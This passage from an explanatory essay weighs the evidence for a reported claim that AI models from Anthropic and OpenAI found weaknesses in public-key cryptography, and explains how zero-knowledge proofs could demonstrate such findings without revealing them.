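Several confirmations are much stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose a reader initially gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and each confirmation is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One confirmation raises the chance to 69 percent. Three independent ones raise it to 99.5 percent, but three that all repeat one source leave it at 69 percent.

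The two competitors' agreement was also less independent than it sounds. A rival's confirmation is normally valuable because companies have good reason to dispute each other's boasts. Here both companies were making the same claim, so each would have cast doubt on its own by exposing the other's. They had also coordinated the statement with each other and with the government. The statement doesn't say whether they found the same weakness, and without dates outsiders can't rule out that one company started looking after hearing of the other's success.

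Still, a joint lie would have been risky, because each company would have had to trust both its own staff and the other's never to reveal it. Anthropic had even more to lose after its initial public offering on November 19 (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026), because shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them.

The companies also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years later. This will divert engineers from other work, but a company with no finding could make the same promise, because it would have to make the move eventually and would bear only the extra expense of doing it early. Outsiders can check the companies' websites, since anyone who connects to a site can see which algorithms it offers, but they can't check internal networks. In December, when the companies made the promise,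 outsiders couldn't yet check any of it.

Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Asked whether RSA-2048 was broken, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, replied "There are things worse than that", then deleted the post. Cloudflare sells security services, so it may gain from customers' alarm. The NCSC, which had been briefed in secret, kept its target of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. This suggests that it did not expect the weaknesses to become usable very soon, or thought organizations could not move faster.

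The NSA's confirmation, the best of this evidence, makes it very likely that the companies found something real. But none of the evidence reveals much about how serious the weaknesses are. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

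### What rivals could work out

The affected algorithms are probably public-key ones, given the advice to switch to post-quantum standards. Those standards replace public-key algorithms, which let two computers agree on a key without any earlier contact, or let anyone verify a signature. They don't replace ciphers such as AES, so switching would not help if the weakness were in AES.

The Financial Times reported that RSA-2048 was safe, which narrowed the possibilities further. Sina's *据悉OpenAI与Anthropic的研究结果未危及RSA-2048加密* (2026), a Chinese newswire item, repeated this within hours. The NSA's guidance offers weaker clues. The agency told operators to remove several algorithms, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA didn't call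 the listed algorithms broken and that none of them was approved for national security systems. Officials also helped decide what the companies would disclose, and may have chosen wording that would mislead a rival.

The most useful information in the announcement for a rival is that AI models can find such weaknesses at all. China learned something similar from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. A foreign laboratory now knows that the search is worth funding, and can try its own models on a fairly short list of algorithms. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs", and used this to argue against slowing such research. A rival that cannot repeat the discovery has a reason to try to steal it. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

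Rivals can also protect themselves without knowing which algorithm is weak, by replacing all the older public-key ones. A government that distrusts the NSA may prefer to develop its own standards, as China has been doing. Until a rival finishes replacing the old algorithms, it has to assume that American agencies might be able to read some of its messages.

A mathematical weakness therefore stays useful for longer than a zero-day. A patch can close a software flaw within days, but old algorithms will stay in use for years. Replacing them also protects only new messages, because anyone who has recorded the old ones can still read them after learning how to break the algorithm. A government that announces such a weakness without naming it gives up much less than one that burns a flaw in the way Neuman and Poznansky proposed, so its announcement is weaker evidence of resolve.

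### How to prove something without revealing it

A small example shows how a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Quire crashes whenever two numbers in a file add up to 500, where we keep only the last three digits of every sum. Suppose also that such a pair is hard to find, though it is actually easy. The finder knows that 137 and 363 work and wants to prove that they have a working pair without revealing the numbers.

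The finder splits each secret number into three random pieces, and puts one piece of each in each of three sealed envelopes.

| | Envelope A | Envelope B | Envelope C | Total (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of 137 | 412 | 905 | 820 | 137 |
| Pieces of 363 | 258 | 671 | 434 | 363 |
| Published sum | 670 | 576 | 254 | 500 |

The finder publishes only the sums in the bottom row. A checker confirms that they add up to 500, then picks two envelopes at random. The finder opens them, and the checker confirms that the pieces inside match the published sums. The checker has now seen two of the three pieces of each secret number, but the third could be anything from 0 to 999, so the checker has learned nothing about either number.

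A cheat whose numbers don't add up to 500 must have at least one envelope that doesn't match its published sum. The cheat escapes only if the checker leaves that envelope closed, which happens at most one time in three. Over 20 rounds with new random pieces, the chance of escaping every time is at most about one in 3.5 billion.

The same idea works for a real program.

1. The finder and the checker agree on the exact version of Quire and on what counts as a failure, such as writing outside the reserved memory.
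2. They translate the program into a long list of simple arithmetic steps.
3. The finder runs Quire on the secret file and records the result of every step.
4. The finder splits and seals these results. Hash commitments take the place of the envelopes.
5. The checker opens a random selection and confirms that each step follows the rules and that the last one is the agreed failure.

Multiplications and comparisons need a more elaborate way of splitting the numbers. The finder can also derive the checker's random choices from a hash of the sealed results, which replaces the exchange with the checker with a single file that anyone can check later.

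Researchers have done this with real flaws, though only ones already public. In 2021 DARPA announced that the American software company Galois had proved that it knew of a memory flaw in a graphics tool for the Game Boy Advance. Convincing the other party took about eight minutes. A later system, Cheesecloth, produced similar proofs for the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL and a flaw in FFmpeg. Trail of Bits and academic cryptographers worked from machine code instead of source code and proved that they could solve hacking exercises written for a small processor used in embedded devices.

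The amount of computation a proof needs depends mostly on how many steps the program takes before it fails. If a system could prove 10,000 steps per second (an invented figure), a crash after a million steps would take 100 seconds to prove, and a browser crash after a billion steps would take about 28 hours. Cheesecloth reduces the work by calculating in advance whatever doesn't depend on the secret. It also saves work by revealing some information about which parts of the program ran, which gives an attacker a hint about where the flaw is.

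Even a perfect proof of this kind has to identify the program, so attackers learn where to search. Like an opened report in Anthropic's ledger, it also doesn't establish whether an AI system found the flaw or whether somebody else already knew about it.

### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers used a zero-knowledge proof for a cryptographic result they withheld. They estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits, its basic units, could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin within minutes. No quantum computer that large exists, but earlier estimates of the required size were much higher. The new estimate is lower because it relies on a more efficient circuit, the list of operations the computer would carry out. Google kept the circuit secret to avoid helping attackers.

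It published a zero-knowledge proof about the circuit instead. A public program ran the secret circuit on thousands of test inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. The proof showed that the program had accepted a circuit of the stated size. Outsiders could therefore check the central claim months or years before anyone could build the machine.

Trail of Bits soon published a proof that appeared to beat Google's figures, although it had no better circuit. It had used mistakes in the public program to make a circuit appear smaller than it was. Google corrected the program, and its scientific result still stood. This shows that a zero-knowledge proof is only as good as the program that defines what it proves, much as a computer-checked proof depends on how its theorem is stated.

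Anthropic and OpenAI's statement mentions neither a zero-knowledge proof nor a hash. A hash commitment would have let them prove later what they had found by December 5, but not that it was true. A zero-knowledge proof could have shown that the finding was true without their ever revealing it.

If either company can completely break an algorithm, it could prove this without saying which one. Outsiders could create a new public key for each of ten algorithms, and the company could prove that it had worked out at least one of the matching secret keys. If the attack takes too much computation to run, the company would instead need a proof about the attack's size, as Google did, and would have to write a checking program that outsiders trust. Either proof would also help rivals, who would learn that the weakness is serious and that it affects one of a few algorithms.
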